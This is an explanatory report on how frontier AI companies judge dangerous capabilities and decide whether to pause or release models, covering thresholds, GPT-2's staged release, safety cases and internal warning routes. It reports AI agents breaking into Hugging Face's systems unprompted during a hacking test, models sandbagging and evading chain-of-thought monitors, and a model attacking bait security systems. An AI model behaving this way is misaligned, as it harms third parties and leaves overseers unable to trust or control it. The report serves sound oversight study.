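# Deciding Whether to Pause or Release a Dangerous AI Capability: Company Boards, Employees and Outside Oversight

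## What is being decided?

Frontier models are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability yet reached. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Occasionally one of these companies learns that a new model can do something dangerous, such as break into computer networks or help a novice make a biological weapon. People at the company then usually decide what happens to the model. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules", and argued for binding national rules.

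The choice people usually call "pause or release" is actually several decisions that come up at different times. A company can say yes to one and no to another about the same model.

### How a model is made, and where surprises come from

A frontier model is a neural network, a huge set of numbers called weights (or parameters) that determine how the network turns an input into an output. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts. Much of the post-training that follows is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good outputs and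 penalises bad ones. Developers typically alternate post-training with testing until the model does what they want, so they have many chances to stop.

A model can gain abilities in training that its developer did not choose. OpenAI trained GPT-2 (2019) only to predict the next word on 8 million web pages, but the model could also translate, summarise and answer questions in a rudimentary way. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that varied web text already contains demonstrations of such tasks, so a model learns them as it gets better at prediction. Later training can also produce abilities the developer did not choose. Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview (2026) on security work. Its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security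 Worries*. Understanding how a program works makes it easier to see how it can fail.

The developer may not be the first to notice a new capability. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) concerns the ability to read what a neural network does directly from its weights. Models from late 2025 could barely do this, but in July 2026 Anthropic's Opus 5 got 28 of 29 cases right. Researchers at MIT reported the skill before any of the companies did, which suggests it was a side effect of other training. Outsiders cannot confirm this because they cannot see how the companies train their models, and the companies may have trained the newer ones on similar tasks.

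### Six separate decisions

A capability threshold is a level of ability that a company has written down in advance as calling for stronger safeguards or a halt. A threshold may show that a finding is serious, but the company still has to decide what to do about it.

| Decision | What the company can still undo | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Continue training | Almost everything: it can stop the run and lock away or delete the weights | The company, and outsiders if someone steals the weights or the model reaches systems beyond its test environment |
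| Allow internal deployment | Access, but not easily the work the model has already done | Staff and company systems first, then anyone who relies on what the company builds with the model |
| Allow limited release | Each user's access, but not what users have learned or leaked | The chosen users and the people they serve |
| Allow general release | Access and weak safeguards, but not harm already done or copies that others trained on the model's outputs | Everyone, including people who never use it |
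| Publish open weights | Nothing | Everyone, for as long as anyone keeps a copy |
| Publish or disclose a research result | Nothing, once people able to use it have understood it | Everyone who depends on whatever the result weakens |

A company does not have to work through these in order, or give one answer for a whole model. In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as heavily used inside the company, available to certain customers and unavailable to everyone else. OpenAI set different levels of access for different abilities of the same model. In September 2026 it announced that Astra would soon be generally released, but that the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities would go only to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

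Written policies also separate decisions about deployment from decisions about development. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the evaluation group METR compared twelve companies' safety frameworks. Nine contained conditions for halting deployment and eight contained conditions for halting development, but only six contained both. Amazon, Naver and xAI had promised not to deploy a model in some circumstances, but had not promised to stop developing it.

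Training is not fully isolated, though it looks like the safest stage in the table because the weights sit on the company's own machines. Lehane listed stronger isolation for research workloads and closer monitoring of models that use software tools during training among OpenAI's newer safeguards. Both would have little use if a model in training could not reach other systems.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by the safety organisation Apollo Research, starts from the observation that AI companies deploy their newest models internally first. A company can easily withdraw access to such a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes pausing internal access to a model after failures that the company's tests had missed, then restoring part of it. Undoing the work a model has already done is harder. Anthropic gave the example of a model that alters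 the results of AI safety research, which could leave later models less safe than their makers believed and harm people who had never heard of the first model. Those people have little means of checking for such risks. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes policymakers and the public as ill-equipped even to measure the risks because they lack information.

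A limited release can be a safety measure. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and dozens of other organisations so that they could repair their own code before a model like it became widely available. But access has to stay limited for this to work. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers first, intending to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

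In a general release, the company normally keeps the weights and lets people use the model over the internet, so it can add filters or switch the model off. But anyone who collects enough of the model's outputs can train another model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that distillation can speed the spread of advanced abilities even when a model's weights stay private.

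### A dangerous model and a dangerous result

The last row of the table differs in kind from the others because it concerns a result, which is a piece of knowledge, rather than a model. A frontier model is a large file that needs expensive chips to run, and its owner can guard, filter or delete it. A new attack on a cipher, by contrast, may fit into a few pages, works without the model that found it, and stays with everyone who has read it. Other people can also discover it independently.

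Two announcements from 2026 show how differently a company may treat results of the same type. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which computers use to check that a message or website is genuine. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The model Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours for about $100,000. The attack cut the expected work of breaking a small version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, and then published everything, including demonstration code. It could do this because HAWK was only a candidate standard and no system in use depended on it. The company added that researchers should consider what they would do if a model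 broke something people were using.

By December a real case had arisen. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They judged that the public was in no immediate danger, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics, so the companies could not repair them. The remedy is for everyone to switch to newer standards, and the two companies brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027.

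Keeping the result secret gives people more time to make that move, though nobody can say how much. If two laboratories found such weaknesses independently, a third may do so as well, especially now that it knows from the announcement that there is something to look for. Hiding a result also helps little if anyone can ask a model to find it again. Both companies therefore said that they were strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models, so that these would not help to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. So a company that withholds a result must also make decisions about its models. A company that withholds a model must likewise decide whether to publish its methods, because a published method may be enough for others to rebuild the model.

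### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI faced this decision with GPT-2, which it announced on 14 February 2019. The model could continue almost any opening sentence with a page of plausible text. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but held back the full model, the training code and the data. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts and spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped to gain time for discussion before many groups had such a model.

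OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. The first version had 124 million parameters; one of 355 million followed in May, one of 774 million in August and the full model of 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, says the intervals were meant to allow time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI gave outside partners the larger versions early. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. OpenAI said in August that this result had made it more cautious. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to produce propaganda.

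The company still released the full model in November. Readers had given its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public, and OpenAI saw the small increase as a reason to release it. That reasoning has a weakness in any staged release. If a company compares each stage only with the one before, small increases can add up to one it would have refused to make all at once. The 355-million-parameter version had scored 6.07, which is 0.84 points below the full model.

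By then, the delay was in any case keeping little secret. OpenAI had spoken by August with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That same month, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published the weights of their own full-size version in *OpenGPT-2* (2019). Two master's students with no experience of language models had done much of what OpenAI had assumed would be difficult when it delayed release, by adapting another group's public code and using about $50,000 worth of computing. They argued that release would help defenders, since large language models were the best available tool for spotting machine-written text.

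Other critics objected to how OpenAI had decided. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, complained that the company had published a bullet-point list of dangers instead of a risk assessment and had let journalists but not academics try the full model. It also rejected the comparison with "responsible disclosure", in which security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the vendor fixes it. GPT-2 had no vendor who could issue a fix, and OpenAI had set no date for publication. Hugh Zhang, in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), argued that secrecy was the wrong response to this type of danger. He reasoned that tools of deception lose most of their force once the public knows about them, as happened with Photoshop, while knowing about bombs doesn't protect anyone from them. The same magazine published a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn't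 Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that fake media had never been easier to make and that people had never relied more on social media for the truth.

OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but conceded that it could not know of every threat. The lack of evidence could mean that the delay had worked, or equally that GPT-2 had never been very dangerous. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, gave a better defence of the delay. He told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and had to start producing them.

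### Who has a say

Several groups of people can influence these decisions today:

- Researchers train and test the model, and are often the first to see what it can do.
- Safety staff judge how dangerous an ability is and recommend safeguards.
- Executives normally decide whether to go ahead.
- Directors sit on the company's board and oversee the executives.
- Outside evaluators test the model or review the company's safety claims, usually with access that the company grants.
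- Governments make the law, and may hear of a finding before the public does.

The people who know most about a finding usually work for the company that gains from releasing it, and this complicates every part of the decision. The gain can be very large. When Axios reported on Astra in September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. They had to convince investors that they were growing fast and governments that their models were safe enough. In 2019, when much less money was at stake, EFF already doubted that a single research organisation could assess its own work objectively.

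The people who know most about a capability may also not know enough about it. Alongside the HAWK attack, Mythos Preview found a faster attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The model took about a week. Two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, then took nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct.

Outsiders could supply expertise and independence, but they depend on the company for access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford study, pointed out that auditors with early access to a model may fear losing it if they report unflattering findings. It proposed that a neutral board, rather than the developer, should decide who gets access.

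## How does a company judge that a capability is dangerous?

Most frontier companies try to decide what would count as dangerous before they have a finished model to judge. METR proposed policies for doing this in 2023, and a first company tried one that September, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff work out how a harm could happen, set a threshold, test the model against it, consult experts and then reach a conclusion.

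### From threat model to threshold

A threat model describes how harm could happen: who would act, what the AI would add, and what would follow. OpenAI tracks an ability closely only if the threat meets five conditions. There must be a plausible route from the ability to the harm, and staff must be able to measure the ability. The harm must be severe, it must be something people could not already cause with the tools of about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to repair. Three areas currently qualify.

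| Area | High threshold | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives a novice meaningful help, beyond what 2021 tools offered, in making a known biological or chemical threat | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a new or regulated one from start to finish once someone connects it to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | The model lets attackers work on a much larger scale, by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the search for useful flaws and their exploitation | The model, unaided, finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and writes working attacks for them; or, given only a broad goal, it devises and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets |
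| AI self-improvement | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | The model automates AI research fully, shown either by an agent better than human research scientists or by new model generations arriving in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months |

The fixed baselines of 2021 and 2024 guard against the weakness in GPT-2's staged release, where OpenAI compared each version with the one before. But for the self-improvement row, if OpenAI relied on the speed of progress alone, it would confirm that the threshold had been crossed only after months of the acceleration it wanted to be warned about.

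OpenAI may still develop and release a model that reaches High in cybersecurity. It must protect the model against theft during development, add safeguards against misuse before releasing it to outsiders, and add safeguards against misalignment before deploying it internally at large scale. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI needs safeguards during development too, even if it never intends to release the model. It must also halt further development until it has specified which safeguards and security controls would be good enough. OpenAI can therefore end the halt by writing a standard, and it also judges whether the model meets that standard.

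Because an ability must be measurable to make the main list, a danger that nobody can measure yet stays off it. OpenAI puts long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of actions without human direction) and the undermining of safeguards in a separate research class, with no High or Critical thresholds. Yet in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a hacking test, without any malicious user telling them to. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the next month, conceded that the company needed a broader approach than the current framework.

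Anthropic and Google DeepMind have set their thresholds differently from OpenAI. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026, had a weapons threshold close to OpenAI's High level for biology. It had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, which it listed for further study. Its first threshold for AI research was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 set a higher bar for automated research, which was a model that could replace any Google team working on improving AI, at similar cost. It also had a cyber threshold, which a model reaches when its help with serious attacks adds expected harm on a severe scale. To apply that threshold, Google DeepMind has to estimate how many attackers there are and what they would do. OpenAI's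 wording only requires it to establish what the model can do, which is easier to test but a weaker guide to how much harm will follow.

### How much harm counts as severe?

OpenAI uses two definitions of severe harm. Under the 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet OpenAI's legal duties in California and the European Union, covers the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident. An attack on hospital computers that killed 60 people and cost $5 billion would easily meet the 2026 definition but fall far short of the 2025 one.

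OpenAI set the higher bar so that the worst risks would get the most attention, and said that its other safety work covers lesser harms. The lower figures in the newer document make its definition of a disaster much broader, but the ability that triggers stronger safeguards has stayed the same. The document sorts models into tiers, and in biology and cybersecurity the second and third tiers repeat the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word.

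The newer document adds two kinds of risk, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation and most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory. For manipulation, it expects to rely more on monitoring how people use a model after release than on testing beforehand.

### From test scores to a finding

Companies can't test a model by letting it attack a real power grid, so they use tests that stand in for the real danger. OpenAI decides beforehand what score on each test would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. A low score can help rule that out, but because a high score does not prove that the model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI follows it with slower checks: specialists try to draw dangerous results out of the model, OpenAI consults experts, and third parties run longer evaluations. OpenAI then decides whether the model has reached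 the threshold by making what it calls "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives an unusually full example. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for software flaws that are already public. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen the answers in training (contamination), so it built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two unreported flaws. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built one attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control.

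OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. That seems reasonable, but it required judgement. The threshold requires success against many hardened critical systems, and the published examples come from V8, one browser and one operating system. OpenAI had to decide whether these were enough to generalise from.

### When the evidence is unclear

OpenAI had acted before most of this evidence was available. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, and OpenAI tightened security for that reason. OpenAI says its general practice has been to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. Anthropic applied the same reasoning in May 2025, when it put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could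 not rule out that the model had reached the company's weapons threshold.

The rule reduces misses and increases false alarms. Suppose that 100 models come up for review, that ten of them really are over a threshold, and that the tests turn out as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Test result | Models over the threshold | Models below it |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous | 6 | 2 |
| Unclear | 3 | 18 |
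| Clearly safe | 1 | 70 |

A company that acts only on clear evidence of danger restricts eight models, catching six of the ten dangerous ones and raising two false alarms. A company that follows the "cannot rule out" rule restricts 29 models, catching nine of the dangerous ones and raising 20 false alarms. The second company catches three more dangerous models but raises 18 more false alarms, or six for each extra dangerous model caught.

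Restricting a model with unclear results is the better choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, where *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, *M* is the harm from a miss and *F* is the harm from a false alarm. In the example, *p* is 3 in 21, or one in seven, so the rule is worth following if a miss does more than six times as much harm as a false alarm.

The rule is easy to defend at the High threshold, where a false alarm leads to some extra safeguards and a missed danger could kill many people. It is harder to defend at the Critical threshold, where a false alarm may halt development. The rule also becomes less informative as models improve. If every new model does well on the tests, they will all land in the unclear row and the company will restrict all of them, which may be the right policy but would not require tests.

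The one dangerous model in the bottom row escapes under either rule, because its tests came back clean.

### How a test can mislead

Testers may underestimate what a model can do. A model that fails a task with one set of instructions may succeed with better tools, more attempts or more time, and attackers will try all of these. OpenAI therefore treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do in real use. Taken strictly, this undermines using low scores to conclude that a model is below a threshold, because a lower bound does not show how much more the model could do. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried about as hard as a determined attacker would and the model still fell well short of the threshold.

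The length of a test matters too. In 2026, OpenAI paused internal access to a model because of failures during its use. The model was built for long tasks, so it ran for longer and had more chances to do something unwanted. OpenAI turned these failures into new tests that will catch them if they recur, but it could do this only after they had happened.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, for instance by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises either to find a testing method that overcomes sandbagging or to assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. But OpenAI first has to suspect sandbagging, and that has become harder. Its monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra's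 release, reported that Astra could underperform in tests without the monitors noticing. Astra had more control over its chain of thought than Sol and was less likely to write anything incriminating there. These results came largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so they are much stronger evidence that it can do so than that it does so unprompted.

Sandbagging did not hide Astra's hacking skill, which OpenAI had already put at the highest level. It matters more when a company is reassured by a low score or good behaviour. In one experiment, OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking tasks and included security systems as bait, which a model might break into instead of solving the task. Sol targeted the bait in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. OpenAI took this as a sign of better alignment, and it may well be, but a model that had recognised the bait would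 have produced the same result.

In an open letter of October 2026, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor and urged companies not to go ahead with developments that make this worse. OpenAI had just fired all three from its safety and alignment staff, so they were not neutral, but the company's own results support them on this point.

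Tests can also become too easy. Once a model scores 100%, the test cannot show how far the model's ability exceeds it, or how much the next model improves. Contamination, by contrast, makes a model look more capable than it is. OpenAI's 20 newer flaws helped with both problems, but 20 is a small sample, and developers may train later models on data that includes them.

### Does a safety case change who has to prove what?

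A company must still weigh scores, expert opinions and doubts to reach a decision. Some industries in which failures can kill people, such as aviation and nuclear power, bring the evidence together in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

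*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out four kinds of argument that an AI company could make for a model's safety. The company could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that the controls around it are strong enough, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The argument from inability is the simplest, and OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it had relied until then on its models' limitations. The finding on Astra rules out that argument for hacking, so the company now has to argue from control and trustworthiness. Its main tool for checking both, the chain of thought, has meanwhile become less dependable.

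On 28 September 2026 OpenAI applied the idea to training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company described full safety cases as a "north star" and admitted that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings new complexity. Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, described the procedure:

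- The safety case covers alignment training, the isolation of the model from other systems, and live monitoring.
- Another member of staff writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
- Senior leaders review the case, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can stop the run.
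- The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If a new problem may invalidate the case, OpenAI activates a plan to pause all the runs concerned.
- Internal oversight bodies such as the board's Safety and Security Committee can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.

A safety case shifts the burden of proof if the run stays stopped until someone has made the case, and if the case can fail. On paper, OpenAI's guidelines meet both conditions. They go further than the company's Frontier Governance Framework, under which OpenAI documents why a risk is acceptable but no reviewer has a stated veto. The veto is the strongest part of the guidelines because reviewers with doubts don't have to win a majority.

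There are still good reasons to be cautious. The reviewers Bu lists all work for OpenAI, and the company doesn't have to convince anyone outside it. Under the guidelines, OpenAI should publish the results of investigations into serious misalignment, but Bu mentions no duty to publish the safety cases themselves. OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August because, it said, new safety and security requirements were in place, but it didn't publish the guidelines until a month later, and it was still introducing the procedure when it announced it. The best evidence that the procedure works would be a run that a reviewer stopped, or a plan that the training team changed because of a dissent report.

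The procedure also depends on people having the time and freedom to object. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued in October that the company rushed from one launch to the next without leaving enough time for care. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he blamed the culture rather than a missing rule, while OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. His complaint does not show that the reports never changed a decision, but the launch date should not set the deadline for a report that is meant to be able to stop the launch. Wang, one of the three fired employees, had co-led OpenAI's safety case programme. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. If so, OpenAI may have trouble finding people to write candid dissent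 reports.

The guidelines look like a real change in the default inside OpenAI, though outsiders can do little to enforce it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments consider using safety cases to check whether companies comply with future regulation. A company would then have to convince someone outside it that its argument holds.

OpenAI does not appear to have written the new procedure into the Preparedness Framework yet. It promised on 18 August to "evolve" the framework, and on 28 September it was still working on a document to codify the new practices. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new Preparedness Framework between 7 October and 9 November. The April 2025 version, in which OpenAI promises to halt development at Critical, therefore still seems to be in force.

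OpenAI has proposed that all developers share a set of thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), on the news site ai-today.org, the first check would measure how well people can monitor a model. A model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, would be one sign that it had reached a threshold. Such a threshold would apply to a model's general ability, so a company would not need a separate threat model for every danger. But OpenAI left open where to set the threshold and what a developer would have to do to pass the check.

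## How does a warning reach the people who decide?

The staff who test a model are usually the first to see a warning, but they rarely have the power to act on it. An appendix to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes how a warning gets from those testers to the chief executive and board. OpenAI has a separate, much faster route for a model that is currently misbehaving.

### From the testers to the chief executive

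A finding enters the slow route only if the framework covers the model. OpenAI applies the framework to every frontier model it plans to release and to big changes in how people can use an existing one, such as publishing its weights. The framework also covers agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) that stay inside the company, if they are substantially more capable than earlier systems. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of OpenAI, decides doubtful cases.

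Most of the required testing comes shortly before deployment. OpenAI schedules tests earlier in development only if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk by then, so the warning comes late if the forecasts underestimate the risk.

The testers put their results into a Capabilities Report, with anything that affects how reliable those results are. The Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper research. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways harm could still happen, how well each safeguard works and how much risk would remain. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them too weak and propose better ones. It tries to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing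 the risk.

The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. OpenAI's leaders also appoint the group's members and its chair, who has the final say on the group's own decisions. Members serve for one year and the leaders may reappoint them, so a member who often recommends delay depends for reappointment on the people who wanted to launch.

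The leaders don't even have to wait for the advice. OpenAI states that they can decide without the group's participation, so that it cannot "filibuster". This is sensible, since a committee that never finished its review could otherwise block a launch without arguing against it. But the clause lets a chief executive launch a model before the review is done, as well as halt a dangerous project immediately. If the clause allowed leaders only to stop a project without the group, they could still act quickly in an emergency but couldn't launch before the review was finished.

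The Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, sits above the chief executive. The Foundation says that the committee governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI and that Zico Kolter chairs it. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Under the framework, the chief executive does not have to wait for the committee's approval before a launch.

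| Who at OpenAI | What they do | Power over the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation staff | Test the model and write up the results | Advise |
| Safety Advisory Group | Judges the threshold, the safeguards and the remaining risk | Advises |
| Chief executive or delegate | Decides, and accepts any remaining risk | Can stop the model or let it go ahead |
| Safety and Security Committee | Reviews decisions and asks for reports | Oversees; the board can reverse the decision |
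| Other employees | Can request a summary of the test results and the group's advice | Told on request, with limits for highly sensitive information |

OpenAI (2026) kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation when it added the Frontier Governance Framework. The new framework's section on responsibility mostly names companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for compliance with the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI refers back to the same appendix for details of who decides on a deployment. The law has added a second set of overseers, the Irish company's directors, who oversee the most serious risks for EU purposes. OpenAI presents these directors with important changes to the framework, but does not describe how a warning about a particular model would reach them.

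In August 2026, OpenAI responded to its doubts about Astra by expanding its testing, pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, and slowing the model's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

Outsiders can see that result, but they can't tell whether the chief executive followed the Safety Advisory Group or overruled it. OpenAI promises to record the group's decision and reasoning internally. For major deployments it also promises to publish the company's own reasoning, but that may differ from the advice its leaders received. If OpenAI published the group's recommendation beside the final decision, even with sensitive details removed, outsiders could count how often the two differed.

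The first step is also less settled than it appears in the table. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) described a dispute over whether OpenAI still had the team that assessed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI said it still existed. The appendix doesn't assign duties to that team by name, so OpenAI could reorganise it without changing the published procedure.

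There is a bigger gap for research results. The Preparedness Framework covers developing and deploying models. If an unreleased model finds a way to break a cipher, the testers can report that as evidence of what the model can do. But the framework has no step for deciding whether to publish the attack, whom to warn or how long to keep it secret. OpenAI and Anthropic had to answer those questions in December 2026.

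### The other companies' routes

Under the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has since been rewritten, Anthropic gave its safety official a share in the decision. Staff sent a report on the model's capabilities to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member charged with making the policy work. Those two decided whether the model was safely below a threshold and whether to deploy it. If they chose to go ahead, they first had to share the decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board.

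So Anthropic's directors were informed before a deployment, but the policy did not require their approval. The officer had much more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group, but was not necessarily more independent of the company's ambitions. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer.

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reached an alert threshold, set below the level of real danger, triggered a response plan. The plan then had to be reviewed and approved by corporate bodies such as the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. These bodies could hold up a plan by withholding approval, so they did more than advise. But Google DeepMind named the councils only as examples, so an outsider could not tell which one would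 handle a given warning. Google DeepMind also aimed to inform governments if a model posed a serious risk to public safety that the company had not managed to reduce.

Meta and xAI have published less about who does what. In Meta's Frontier AI Framework of 2025, reviewers assess the risk that remains after safeguards, and a leadership team then approves the release, asks for more testing or requires more safeguards. xAI's Risk Management Framework of the same year provides for "risk owners", people responsible for reducing particular risks, but gives much less detail about how their warnings would reach the company's leaders.

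None of these routes reliably carries a warning outside the company when the model is never released. For its *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, asked companies whether they had a written policy requiring them to notify outside authorities when a model exceeded their own limit for unacceptable risk, even if they would not release it. A company that shelves such a model has no launch report to publish, though thieves could still steal the weights and other laboratories may be close to building something similar.

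The answers also show how much the staffing behind these routes can differ. One company listed a product safety team of one full-time employee, who worked on immediate problems such as preventing jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training). Another reported several teams for alignment, evaluation and governance. A company can easily copy OpenAI's table, but it can't carry out the first row without staff who have time to test a model properly.

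Outside graders have given these arrangements low marks. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the process. Overall scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve for each criterion would still have scored only 52%, so there were many criteria that no company met well.

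The Future of Life Institute grades companies more broadly. Its expert panel looks at conduct as well as documents, across six areas that include governance and accountability. In its July 2025 index, Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. Both exercises have limits. A framework can score badly because it is short, or well because its writers know what graders look for. Both sets of marks also predate OpenAI's changes to many of its procedures between August and November 2026.

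### The fast route for incidents

A company can take days over a Capabilities Report if the model is idle, but not if an agent is breaking out of its test environment. The Preparedness Framework has a fast track for risks that develop quickly. OpenAI can ask the Safety Advisory Group to process a report urgently, and the group's chair coordinates an immediate reaction with the company's leaders. But the fast track has no deadline, and senior people still have to read the report, meet and decide.

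After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a route that bypasses most of them. OpenAI described it on 18 August:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) that it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.
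2. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system brings concerning activity to light.
3. If the model has probably violated a critical security boundary, the alert gets the highest priority and the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. Those teams have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

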